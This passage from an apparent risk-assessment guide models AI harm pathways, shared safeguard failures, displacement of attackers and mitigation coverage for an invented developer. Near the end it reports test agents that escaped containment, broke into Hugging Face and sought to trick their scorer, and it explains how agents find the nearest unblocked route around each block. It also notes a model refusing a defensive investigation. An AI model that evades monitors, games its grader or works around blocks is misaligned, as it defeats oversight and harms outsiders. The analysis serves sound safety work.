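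The analysis is useful for finding common causes, but it doesn't give a value for β. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. Two techniques with identical rows might each fail in 1% of cases under deception, or each in 90%. The conditions may also be linked, since a jump in capability could make deception more likely. Dung and Mai describe their work as exploratory and expect future experiments to change it.

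### How much are layers worth?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues for layered safeguards anyway, because no current safeguard is reliable enough alone. Attacks on safeguards still succeed fairly often, although less often than before. The report compares layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections a lot even though none works every time. A developer might combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a monitor. Other layers can be outside the AI, such as controls on the materials for a biological attack.

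This case and Dung and Mai's warning are compatible because they mostly concern different layers. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, and they accept that such measures may be valuable because they work differently. But the report's case assumes that the layers are independent, and Dung and Mai question that assumption. Filters and monitors that a company builds from the same model may not work as differently from each other as masks and vaccines do.

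The argument for layers is therefore strong only when the layers work by different means and aren't variations on one idea. Yang's figures also support this. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one faulty sensor or component can't defeat them all. In practice, developers seldom measure the difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

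Human reviewers need the same scrutiny. People tend to trust AI systems more than they should, which researchers call automation bias. If a reviewer sees the monitor's result first and usually agrees with it, the two checks work more like one barrier than two. The company could ask reviewers to decide before they see the result, at least for a sample of cases.

### One pathway can change another

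Checking barriers is not enough, because events on one pathway can also change the chance of events on another. Natural disaster researchers have thought about this for longer than AI researchers have. *Reviewing and Visualizing the Interactions of Natural Hazards* (Gill and Malamud, 2014) identified 90 interactions among 21 hazards, mostly cases where one hazard triggers another or makes it more likely. For example, an earthquake can trigger a landslide directly, while a wildfire that strips a hillside of plants makes a landslide more likely when heavy rain comes.

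Both kinds of link occur in the four-pathway example. If an internal agent copies out the weights and a criminal group obtains them, C has triggered B. If a criminal uses the hosted service to look for weaknesses in the developer's own network, A has made B more likely, but somebody still has to break in for a theft to occur.

Pathways can also compete for the same response capacity. Suppose one team investigates both misuse of the hosted service and strange behaviour by internal agents. During a wave of misuse, an alert about an agent may wait two days instead of two hours. This delay makes C more dangerous even though the agent hasn't changed. An annual average hides the problem because the team has enough capacity in most weeks. Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Complex Climate Change Risk Assessment*, add that the response to a risk can itself create risk, so the analyst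 should include the developer's emergency measures. For example, staff might give an agent extra permissions to help clear the backlog.

Slow accumulation is harder to notice because no single event looks important. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived.

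It's hard to say what evidence would refute this idea, because almost any bad news about AI could count as one more small harm. Society also recovers from many shocks and sometimes learns from them. A developer can make the claim more testable by naming what is supposed to get worse and then measuring it. In the example, the developer could measure the outside defences. If repeated small attacks exhausted security staff at power and water companies, O, the chance that those defences fail, might rise from 0.20 to 0.25. The sum of A, B and D would then rise from 3.2% to 4.0% without any change to the developer's own systems. The scope statement excludes gradual harms that involve no single incident, but not gradual changes that make an incident more likely.

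### Precursor pathways

Sometimes the earlier and later events involve different models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes *precursor pathways*, in which a deployed model weakens a company's safety systems and a successor later exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately because it is misaligned, but a well-behaved model could also weaken them if staff came to rely on it too much.

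Suppose the invented developer asks a model to review changes to its containment software. At first, engineers check every review. The model does well, so they check one in ten, then hardly any. Engineers who know the software well leave, and their replacements never learn it in the same detail. A year later, the company introduces a more capable agent. The agent exceeds its authority, and containment fails because of a flaw an engineer would once have caught.

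No step before the last one causes any harm. A safety case for the first model could correctly conclude that the model is safe, because the danger comes from its effect on the defences. The safety case for the second model might then be wrong if it relies on containment tests from before the checks lapsed. An analyst therefore has to examine how each model changes the organisation that will supervise the next one.

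The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international report, initial findings link dependence on AI tools to weaker critical thinking and more automation bias. This makes the drift plausible among engineers but doesn't show how often it happens inside AI companies. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case don't give a frequency either, because they began their work on risk pathways with group brainstorming.

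A developer can monitor with little effort how well its engineers catch faults in the changes that the model reviews, by planting known faults and recording how many the engineers find. If that number falls from one year to the next, the old estimate for containment no longer applies.

### Filling in the tables

The practical work starts with the barriers. For each one, the analyst lists the staff, data, models and vendors it needs, and the main assumption behind it. The invented developer's list might look like this:

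| Barrier | Staff | Data | Model | Vendor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the hosted service | Safety team | Misuse reports | Developer's main model | Cloud company | Dangerous requests look dangerous |
| Protection of the weights | Security team | Access logs | None | Cloud company | Only staff use staff accounts |
| Containment of internal agents | Security team | Access logs | Developer's main model | Cloud company | Agents act the same when nobody is watching |
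| Outside defences | Utility companies' staff | Public security notices | None | Many | Operators install updates before an attack |

Next, the analyst marks everything that appears more than once: the security team, the access logs, the main model and the cloud company. The US nuclear regulator does something similar in its risk models, grouping components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For each marked item, the AI developer works out which barriers would fail with it. A corrupted access log, for example, could hide both a theft and an agent acting outside its limits.

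The assumptions column is the easiest to fill in badly, because people seldom write down what they take for granted. At Fukushima, the important entry would have been "the sea will not reach this height", and it would have appeared beside nearly every generator. It helps to have someone from another team fill in this column.

The interaction table then sets every pathway against every other. The row is the pathway on which something happens first, and the column is the pathway that it affects:

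| First event on | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hosted service | – | More likely: criminals use the service to look for a way into the developer's network | Shared capacity: misuse alerts delay the team that watches agents | None found |
| B: stolen weights | Shared capacity: the theft investigation takes staff from misuse monitoring | – | More likely: intruders loosen an agent's restrictions | More likely: someone uses the stolen model to improve an open-weight one |
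| C: internal agent | More likely: an agent weakens the hosted safeguards | Triggered: an agent copies the weights out | – | None found |
| D: open-weight model | Accumulation: repeated attacks wear down outside defences | Accumulation: the same defences | None found | – |

The direction of a link matters because an agent can trigger a theft by copying the weights out, while a theft only makes it easier for someone to interfere with an agent. Writing "none found" is better than leaving a cell blank, because a reviewer then knows that somebody looked. The table covers only links that start when something happens on a pathway. It doesn't cover how blocking one pathway can send people to another, which needs a separate analysis.

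Four pathways give 12 cells, but 40 would give 1,560, so a developer with a long list should first group pathways that the same barriers would stop. The table also shows only pairs, so the analyst should check for longer chains. Here, C can trigger B, which can make D more likely.

### Recalculating one figure

Most cells in these tables will never have a reliable number. It makes sense to recalculate first for pathways where a shared cause would defeat every barrier, because the figure that assumes barriers fail independently is most misleading there.

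In the example, that pathway is C. An internal agent exceeds its authority with a probability of 0.06 a year, and containment fails with a probability of 0.1, which gives 0.6% a year for both. But according to the list of dependencies, containment relies on the developer's main model. Suppose the agent runs on that model too. A flaw that makes the agent exceed its authority might then also stop the monitor from recognising the problem. If the 0.1 came from tests in which people staged the bad behaviour, those tests wouldn't have included that flaw.

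Suppose the shared flaw is behind a tenth of the cases in which an agent exceeds its authority. The calculation then has two parts:

- Shared flaw: 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.6%. The agent exceeds its authority and containment fails with it.
- Other causes: 0.06 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.54%. Containment fails separately.

C rises from 0.6% to 1.14%, which raises the sum of the four pathways from 3.8% to 4.34%. In the fault tree, the shared flaw becomes a new minimal cut set with only one event.

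The flaw matters even more once the developer tries to reduce the risk. The plan that cut A, B and C by 90% and left D alone had a sum of 0.74%, within the illustrative limit of 1%. Suppose the developer planned to cut C by making containment ten times as reliable. The part of C from other causes would fall to 0.054%, but the shared flaw would still contribute 0.6%. C would then be about 0.65% instead of 0.06%, which would raise the plan's sum to 1.33%, over the limit.

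Moving the monitor to a sufficiently different model could bring C back to 0.6% before any other improvement. To test whether the new model is different enough, the developer can run the same staged incidents past both models and count how many both miss, as Yang did. If each model misses 10% of incidents and their misses are independent, about 10 of 1,000 incidents should get past both. Fifty would be a clear warning that the models share failures.

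Such tests work for barriers that fail fairly often. They can't support a claim that two barriers will fail together only once in a million attempts, because the developer would need about three million attempts without a joint failure to be 95% confident of it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that, at very high reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

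## Predicting what happens after a pathway is blocked

The hypothetical developer has now mapped how its pathways combine and which barriers could fail together. But in every estimate so far, it has assumed that attackers will keep behaving as before. If the developer shuts criminals out of its hosted service, some will give up and others will look for another model.

This displacement sends people to a pathway that was already open, such as D, misuse of another developer's open-weight model. A mitigation can also create a new pathway. For example, a company that logs every dangerous request so that it can investigate them creates a collection that somebody could steal. The analyst can estimate displacement by considering whom the block stops and what they do next. A new pathway may involve different people, so it needs its own entry in the list.

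### The formula

Net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − *s* × *r*)

The gross reduction is the risk that a block would remove if nobody reacted to it. The share of blocked people who switch to another pathway is *s*. Their relative success, *r*, is their success rate there divided by the rate they would have had on the old pathway.

In the four-pathway example, blocking 90% of A removes 1.8 percentage points. Suppose two thirds of the people behind that risk switch to other pathways, where they succeed half as often. Then 1.8 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.6 points return. The four pathways now sum to 2.6% instead of 2.0%, so the reduction from the original 3.8% is 32% instead of 47%.

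If everyone who switches goes to D, its risk rises from 0.4% to 1.0%. The developer won't see this in its own records, because D involves none of its systems. The combined risk from A, B and C falls from 3.4% to 1.6%, so a report on those three alone would show a 53% reduction.

A block achieves nothing when *s* × *r* equals 1, and it increases total harm when the product is above 1. The share who switch (*s*) can't exceed 1, but their relative success (*r*) can, since the new pathway may be easier than the old one. If the two pathways cause different amounts of harm, *r* should compare expected harm, not just the number of successes.

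### Cases where the harm moved

In January 1973, US airports began to screen all passengers for weapons, using metal detectors. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied the effect using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, a statistical method that models several series of numbers together, to track how a change in one kind of attack affected the others. Hijackings fell after screening began, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies, terrorists attacked the buildings less and killed more officials outside them.

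Enders and Sandler counted incidents, and a kidnapping usually endangers far fewer people than the hijacking of a full plane, so their result doesn't show whether the total harm rose or fell. Some of the fall in hijackings may also be due to an agreement against hijackers that the United States and Cuba made in February 1973, only weeks after the screening began.

The evidence from drug policy is stronger and more discouraging. In August 2010, the manufacturer of the opioid painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to misuse. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the next month, and climbed faster where people had previously had easier access to heroin and opioids. Combined deaths from heroin and opioids did not fall, because a heroin death replaced each opioid death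 that the new pill prevented, which means *s* × *r* in the formula was about 1.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* by comparing American states. The states with the most OxyContin misuse before the pill was reformulated in 2010 had the largest falls in misuse afterwards and the largest rises in heroin deaths. They estimate that the reformulation could explain up to 80% of a threefold rise in heroin deaths.

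A fairly small *s* can cancel a benefit when *r* is large, so deaths can stay level even if most people don't switch. Cicero and Ellis (2015) surveyed people in treatment for opioid dependence. Of the 153 who answered the question, about a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs because of the change, and about 70% of that third had chosen heroin. That is roughly 23% of the whole group, so heroin would have to be about four times as deadly as the old pills for the deaths to balance. The samples are too different to take this figure literally. None of these studies could fully measure how many people never started misusing opioids because the old pill was gone, a benefit that might take years to appear.

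### Cases where most of it didn't

British homes once used gas made from coal, which contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed the poison during the 1960s and 1970s, for reasons that had nothing to do with suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report what happened in England and Wales:

| | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
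| Suicides by domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| All other suicides | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

Even if switching methods caused the whole rise in other suicides, that rise offset only about 14% of the reduction. A general fall in suicidal feeling is a poor explanation for the reduction, because suicide kept rising in most other European countries.

Research on ordinary crime is also fairly reassuring. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or target, and it had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell somewhere that the measure didn't cover, perhaps because offenders weren't sure how far it reached. In the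 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

These figures probably miss some displacement, because an evaluator can count burglaries in the next street but would struggle to notice that a burglar had taken up fraud. The 26% is also a share of observations, so it can't be used as *s* in the formula.

### What predicts switching

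The main difference between these cases seems to be whether the motive persists after the pathway is blocked. A suicidal crisis often passes, while a person with an addiction still needs a drug the next day and a terrorist group can plan for years. It also matters how easy the substitute is to get. Heroin deaths rose fastest where heroin was easy to get, whereas no other method of suicide was as readily available as the gas in the kitchen. The substitute also has to serve the same purpose. People who attack an embassy may care more about publicity than about the particular building, and they can also get publicity by killing a diplomat elsewhere.

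For pathway A, this suggests that organised groups will switch much more readily than people acting on impulse. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms, and use them opportunistically. Such a group has little reason to stick with one model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who used major AI systems to make their weapons and tactics more effective. The group has used AI since 2023, so a refusal from one service probably wouldn't make it stop.

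A block on a hosted model can also lead defenders to switch to another model. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead. The need was urgent and the substitute was good enough, and a criminal would switch under the same conditions.

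The developer can make its estimate less arbitrary by splitting the blocked 1.8 points by type of attacker. These invented figures reproduce the averages used above:

| Who the block stops | Risk blocked | Share who switch | Relative success | Risk that returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 0.6 points | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Organised criminals | 0.8 points | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.3 points |
| State-backed groups | 0.4 points | All | 3/4 | 0.3 points |
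| Everyone | 1.8 points | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.6 points |

State-backed groups account for less than a quarter of the blocked risk but half of the risk that returns. If the developer estimated *s* from opportunists, who are probably the easiest to study, it would conclude that displacement hardly matters.

### How long a block on a hosted model holds

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine a future disaster and work out what led to it. They imagined a terrorist attack, aided by AI, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is close to the one in the invented developer's scope statement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper predicts that the model involved will probably be a closed model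 with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

He reasons that developers of closed models can combine many safeguards, and he thinks the best combinations are now very secure against consistent misuse. If he is right, a good block on A leaves most of the remaining misuse risk with other people's models. But he may be overestimating the security of current hosted services. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. Both claims could be true if companies aren't using the best combinations, but an analyst should still demand evidence before accepting that any block is 90% effective.

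The example has a gap because the developer's scope leaves out misuse of other companies' hosted models. If a criminal switches to a competitor's poorly safeguarded closed model, the analysis no longer counts him, so the block appears to have stopped him. The developer should make a separate estimate for criminals who switch this way and report it beside the total, even if it leaves the mitigation to the competitor.

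For open-weight models, much depends on how far they trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on tests of hacking skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for cyber and for general capability:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
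| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Casper, October 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures show it narrowing from the 6 to 10 months measured for most of 2025, but Epoch's latest cyber estimate is at the top of AISI's 2026 range. The two organisations used different tests, and AISI's figure depends on only two recent open-weight models. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

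A model that lags by a few months can still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, the leader in AISI's test, was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the British and American institutes but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. However, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations.

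For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that a comparable open-weight model will appear four to seven months after a closed model first reaches a dangerous level of ability. A developer that spends the first three of those months building good safeguards may have only one to four months left before the open-weight model appears. After that, the best closed models' lead no longer matters for this particular danger, because the open-weight model is already capable enough.

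In the example, suppose relative success on D is a quarter for the first six months and three quarters for the next six. The average for the year is still one half, but the annual rate of risk is 2.3% in the first half of the year and 2.9% in the second. If open-weight models then catch up fully with what the attack requires, *r* reaches 1 and the total rises to 3.2%. The block still prevents 0.6 percentage points of risk, because a third of the people it stops never switch.

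Even these figures may be too low for *r*. Tse and colleagues argue that analysts should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it with further training, not by how it behaves on release. Casper puts the cost of such training at a few thousand dollars at most, and says that about 15,000 models with their safeguards already removed are available online. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, which might make up for a lower success rate per attempt.

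AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can prepare. All this is a reason to use that time well, but it doesn't show that blocks on hosted models are pointless. ORF Middle East claims that restrictions on American models have "relocated the frontier rather than curtailing attacks", since Chinese companies now lead in open-weight releases. Those companies might have released their models anyway, and their lead doesn't show how many attacks the restrictions prevented. There is better evidence that policy is uneven. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones.

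### Mitigations that open new pathways

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that intruders couldn't force open. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and his co-pilot locked him out. The co-pilot then flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Pilots had almost certainly crashed planes on purpose before there were reinforced doors. The doors removed a safeguard against this, because colleagues could no longer break in and stop the pilot. There had also been a warning in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner apparently locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. An analyst could have found this pathway before either crash by asking what the door would do if the dangerous person were inside the cockpit.

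Many airlines responded to Germanwings by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017, arguing that it did not improve safety and that bringing in a crew member to fill the second seat meant opening the door more often, which carried its own risk. None of this shows that the doors were a mistake. Their net effect can't be calculated because nobody knows how many hijackings they have prevented.

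To include a new pathway in the calculation, the analyst subtracts its risk, *N*:

Net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − *s* × *r*) − *N*

In the four-pathway example, the net reduction was 1.2 points after displacement. If the developer's log of dangerous requests added 0.1 points to the annual risk, the net reduction would be 1.1 points. This added risk doesn't depend on the gross reduction, so a mitigation that achieves very little can still add the full risk of the pathway it opens.

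Security updates have a version of this problem, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Rapid patching is one of the few measures that work against all four pathways in the example, but only if the fix reaches users before attackers learn to exploit the flaw.

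Some new pathways open because people change their decisions. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the public. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $1 billion, while releasing the system would earn the developer $10 million and give its customers $20 million in benefits. At a 20% chance of an accident, the developer expects to lose $20 million, so it doesn't release the system. Then safety work cuts the chance to 5%. The developer's expected loss falls to $5 million, so it releases the system, and the rest of society now expects to lose $50 million in exchange for the $20 million in benefits. If the chance were 1%, release would be worthwhile for both the developer and the rest of society.

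Guest and colleagues also warn that safety work can make people feel falsely secure and skip other precautions. They are still confident that these problems are manageable and that alignment work is very beneficial overall. The valley is a reason to have someone other than the developer judge the total risk, but it does not justify leaving systems unsafe.

Tests of what people could do with a model's dangerous abilities can also open another pathway, in which internal agents act outside their authority. In July 2026, OpenAI measured how well several models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. It ran the tests without the full protections of its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately and offline contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging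 Face. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident for METR and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt summarises the findings in a separate post. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, the break-in did not improve their scores.

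In Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new plane that crashes on a test flight and falls on people who weren't passengers. The comparison is apt, but such a crash wouldn't be a reason to stop test flights. A developer that never tests a model without safeguards can't tell what someone who stole it could do with it. But the developer can distinguish safeguards that change the test result from those that only monitor the model. A model that refuses to attack software will look less capable than it is, while a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts the security team needn't affect its score.

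OpenAI had no such monitor running on these tests. It says its current monitor would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says its agents can be over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure when they run with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to improve its monitoring. METR's investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards are, so it does not independently check these figures. OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring in all tests where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools.

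### Nearest unblocked strategy

The July incident also shows how quickly a block can stop working. The agents had been misusing an internal OpenAI service since May, and on 4 July they overloaded it. The next day, the security team closed a route it knew about and removed exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had found other ways to communicate and reach the internet.

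Eliezer Yudkowsky had described this pattern long before, under the name "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a system chooses the plan *x* with the highest score, *U*(*x*). Its developers dislike that plan, so they add a penalty, *P*(*x*), that applies to it and to others they think resemble it. The system now chooses the plan with the highest *U*(*x*) − *P*(*x*). Since *U* hasn't changed, the new plan is likely to be very similar to the old one but escape the penalty.

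Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly. It scores 0 if it admits this, but it could cheat in ten ways that each score between 90 and 100. If the developer finds and penalises nine of them, the agent will use the tenth. The developer has to block all ten before honesty becomes the agent's best plan, and in practice the developer doesn't know that there are ten. The real tests were similar to this example. OpenAI says that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

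People who meet an obstacle may give up because they are tired, frightened or bored, which keeps *s* in the displacement formula well below 1. A system that only maximises a score has no such reason to stop, so *s* can be close to 1. Its next plan may be nearly as good as the last, so *r* can be close to 1 too. When both are, the net reduction from each block is close to zero, even if the block works well.

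Current models aren't such pure optimisers. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board didn't join the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI quotes some that refused because they considered it unethical. Others may not have had the opportunity, so we can't tell from this figure how many would refuse. The problem is also smaller where a system has few options, as in noughts and crosses, where a developer can list every move. A developer can't list everything an agent could do on a computer network.

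Changing the score is a more promising remedy. OpenAI is expanding its training so that models earn rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the example with ten ways to cheat, if an honest "I can't solve this" scored more than 100, the agent would have no reason to look for an eleventh. But the reward has to be accurate, or models will learn to give up on tasks that are merely difficult.

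The developer can estimate *s* × *r* for pathway C by experiment. Suppose that in 100 runs of a sealed test, 30 agents exceed their authority by the same route. The developer blocks that route and runs the test again, and 27 agents exceed their authority by a different route. The block worked every time, but *s* × *r* is 27/30, or 0.9, so violations fall by only 10%. The developer should repeat the test after each further block to check whether the number of violations is falling, and keep its monitors running throughout.

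## Choosing mitigations and calculating the remaining risk

The invented developer now knows its four pathways, the events they share and where attackers may go when one pathway closes. It still has to decide which mitigations to spend money on. According to Jackson and colleagues, today's AI risk assessments can't support measuring how well mitigations work. But the developer can write down what it expects each mitigation to do, and why, and then calculate how much risk would remain.

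### Filling in a coverage matrix

A coverage matrix is a table with a row for every pathway and a column for every mitigation. Where a mitigation helps with a pathway, the cell records the expected effect, the evidence, the person responsible, the assumptions, and the sign that the mitigation has stopped working. These details rarely fit in one table, so it's practical to keep a summary grid and put the details on a separate sheet.

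Suppose the developer is considering four measures. Better safeguards on the hosted service would cut S, the chance that they fail, from 0.2 to 0.02. Tighter security would halve T, the chance that thieves take the weights and misuse them. Stronger containment of internal agents would cut K from 0.1 to 0.01. Helping power and water companies to install security updates would halve O, the chance that outside defences fail, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the developer took each measure on its own, the grid would look like this:

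| Pathway | Hosted safeguards | Weight security | Agent containment | Help for utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misuse of the hosted service | 2.0% → 0.2% | None: users don't need the weights | None: no internal agent involved | 2.0% → 1.0% |
| B: stolen weights | None: thieves run the model without them | 0.8% → 0.4% | Unproven | 0.8% → 0.4% |
| C: internal agent | None: agents don't use the public service | None: the agent can attack without taking the weights | 0.6% → 0.06% | Unproven |
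| D: another developer's open-weight model | None, and may make D worse | None: not the developer's weights | None: not the developer's agents | 0.4% → 0.2% |

Only six of the 16 cells contain a reduction. Most of the others are empty because the measure doesn't act on any step of that pathway. "Unproven" means the measure might help, but the developer has no evidence for a number, so it counts the reduction as zero. Containment could stop an agent from copying the weights out for a thief, but nobody has estimated what share of the 0.8% comes from such thefts. Security updates might stop an agent that has got out, although the fault tree assumes that such an agent succeeds. The warning under D is for displacement.

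The details sheet covers the six cells that contain a reduction:

| Measure | Evidence | Owner | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted safeguards (A) | Red team got dangerous help in 1 of 50 trial campaigns, down from 10 | Head of safety | Real attackers are no better than the red team | Dangerous answers in a weekly sample of conversations |
| Weight security (B) | Outside testers reached the weights in 2 of 10 attempts, down from 4 | Head of security | Employees don't help the thieves | A large transfer that nobody can explain |
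| Agent containment (C) | Monitor missed 1 of 100 staged incidents, down from 10 | Head of agent operations | Real incidents resemble the staged ones | A planted violation raises no alert |
| Help for utilities (A, B, D) | In drills, 10% of utilities were still open to a new flaw after a week, down from 20% | Policy director | Attackers don't seek out the slowest utilities | A utility misses the deadline for an urgent update |

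The evidence column often shows that a mitigation's effect is less certain than the grid suggests. One red-team success in 50 campaigns gives a failure rate of 2%, but if the true rate were 9%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing one success or none. At 9%, the new safeguards would leave a total risk of 2.6% a year instead of 2.0%. The developer should calculate the total with both failure rates, or run more campaigns.

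### Published lists of mitigations

A team that needs ideas for the columns can start from existing lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories. Many of the entries don't specify which risk they address, so a developer can't copy them straight into a coverage matrix. The paper calls for a map from risks to mitigations.

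The two largest subcategories, testing and auditing (127 entries) and risk management (125), make up 30% of the list. Much of this work assesses risk without directly reducing it. A red-team exercise, for example, stops attackers only if somebody fixes the weaknesses it finds. In a coverage matrix, a test usually belongs in the evidence for another measure, and giving it its own column can make a plan look more complete than it is.

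(The MIT team also found that AI assistants missed some mitigations, merged others and occasionally invented some, so it checked the list by hand. A developer that builds its matrix with an AI assistant should do the same.)

An earlier survey suggests that measures differ a lot in how many risks they reach. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The figures below are the lowest and highest shares of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that a measure would be effective:

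| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Audits by outsiders before release | 62% | 87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Support for whistleblower protection varies by only nine percentage points, compared with 33 for filtering. This makes sense because an employee can report almost any danger, while a filter stops only what it can detect.

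These percentages measure agreement among experts, so they can't serve as estimates of effect in a matrix. The experts were also asked to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, including removing dangerous knowledge from a model, which Google DeepMind researchers described the next year as technically elusive. The survey is more useful as a record of what experts favoured in 2024 than as a guide to what works now.

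### Which events matter most

Engineers use importance measures to decide which events in a fault tree deserve attention. Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, proposed such measures to prioritize inspections and improvements at existing nuclear plants.

*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the total risk that would disappear if an event became impossible:

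Fussell-Vesely importance = (*R* − *R*₀) / *R*

Here *R* is the present total and *R*₀ is the total with the event's probability set to zero. *Risk achievement worth* is *R*₁ / *R*, where *R*₁ is the total if the event were certain. It measures the factor by which the total would rise if a protection failed completely.

For the four-pathway example, *R* is 3.65%:

| Event | Total if impossible | Fussell-Vesely importance | Total if certain | Risk achievement worth |
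|---|---|---|---|---|
| O: outside defences fail | 0.60% | 84% | 15.8% | 4.3 |
| S: hosted safeguards fail | 1.78% | 51% | 11.1% | 3.1 |
| T: thieves take and misuse the weights | 2.95% | 19% | 20.5% | 5.6 |
| K: containment fails | 3.07% | 16% | 8.9% | 2.4 |
| W: someone misuses an open-weight model | 3.30% | 9% | 20.5% | 5.6 |
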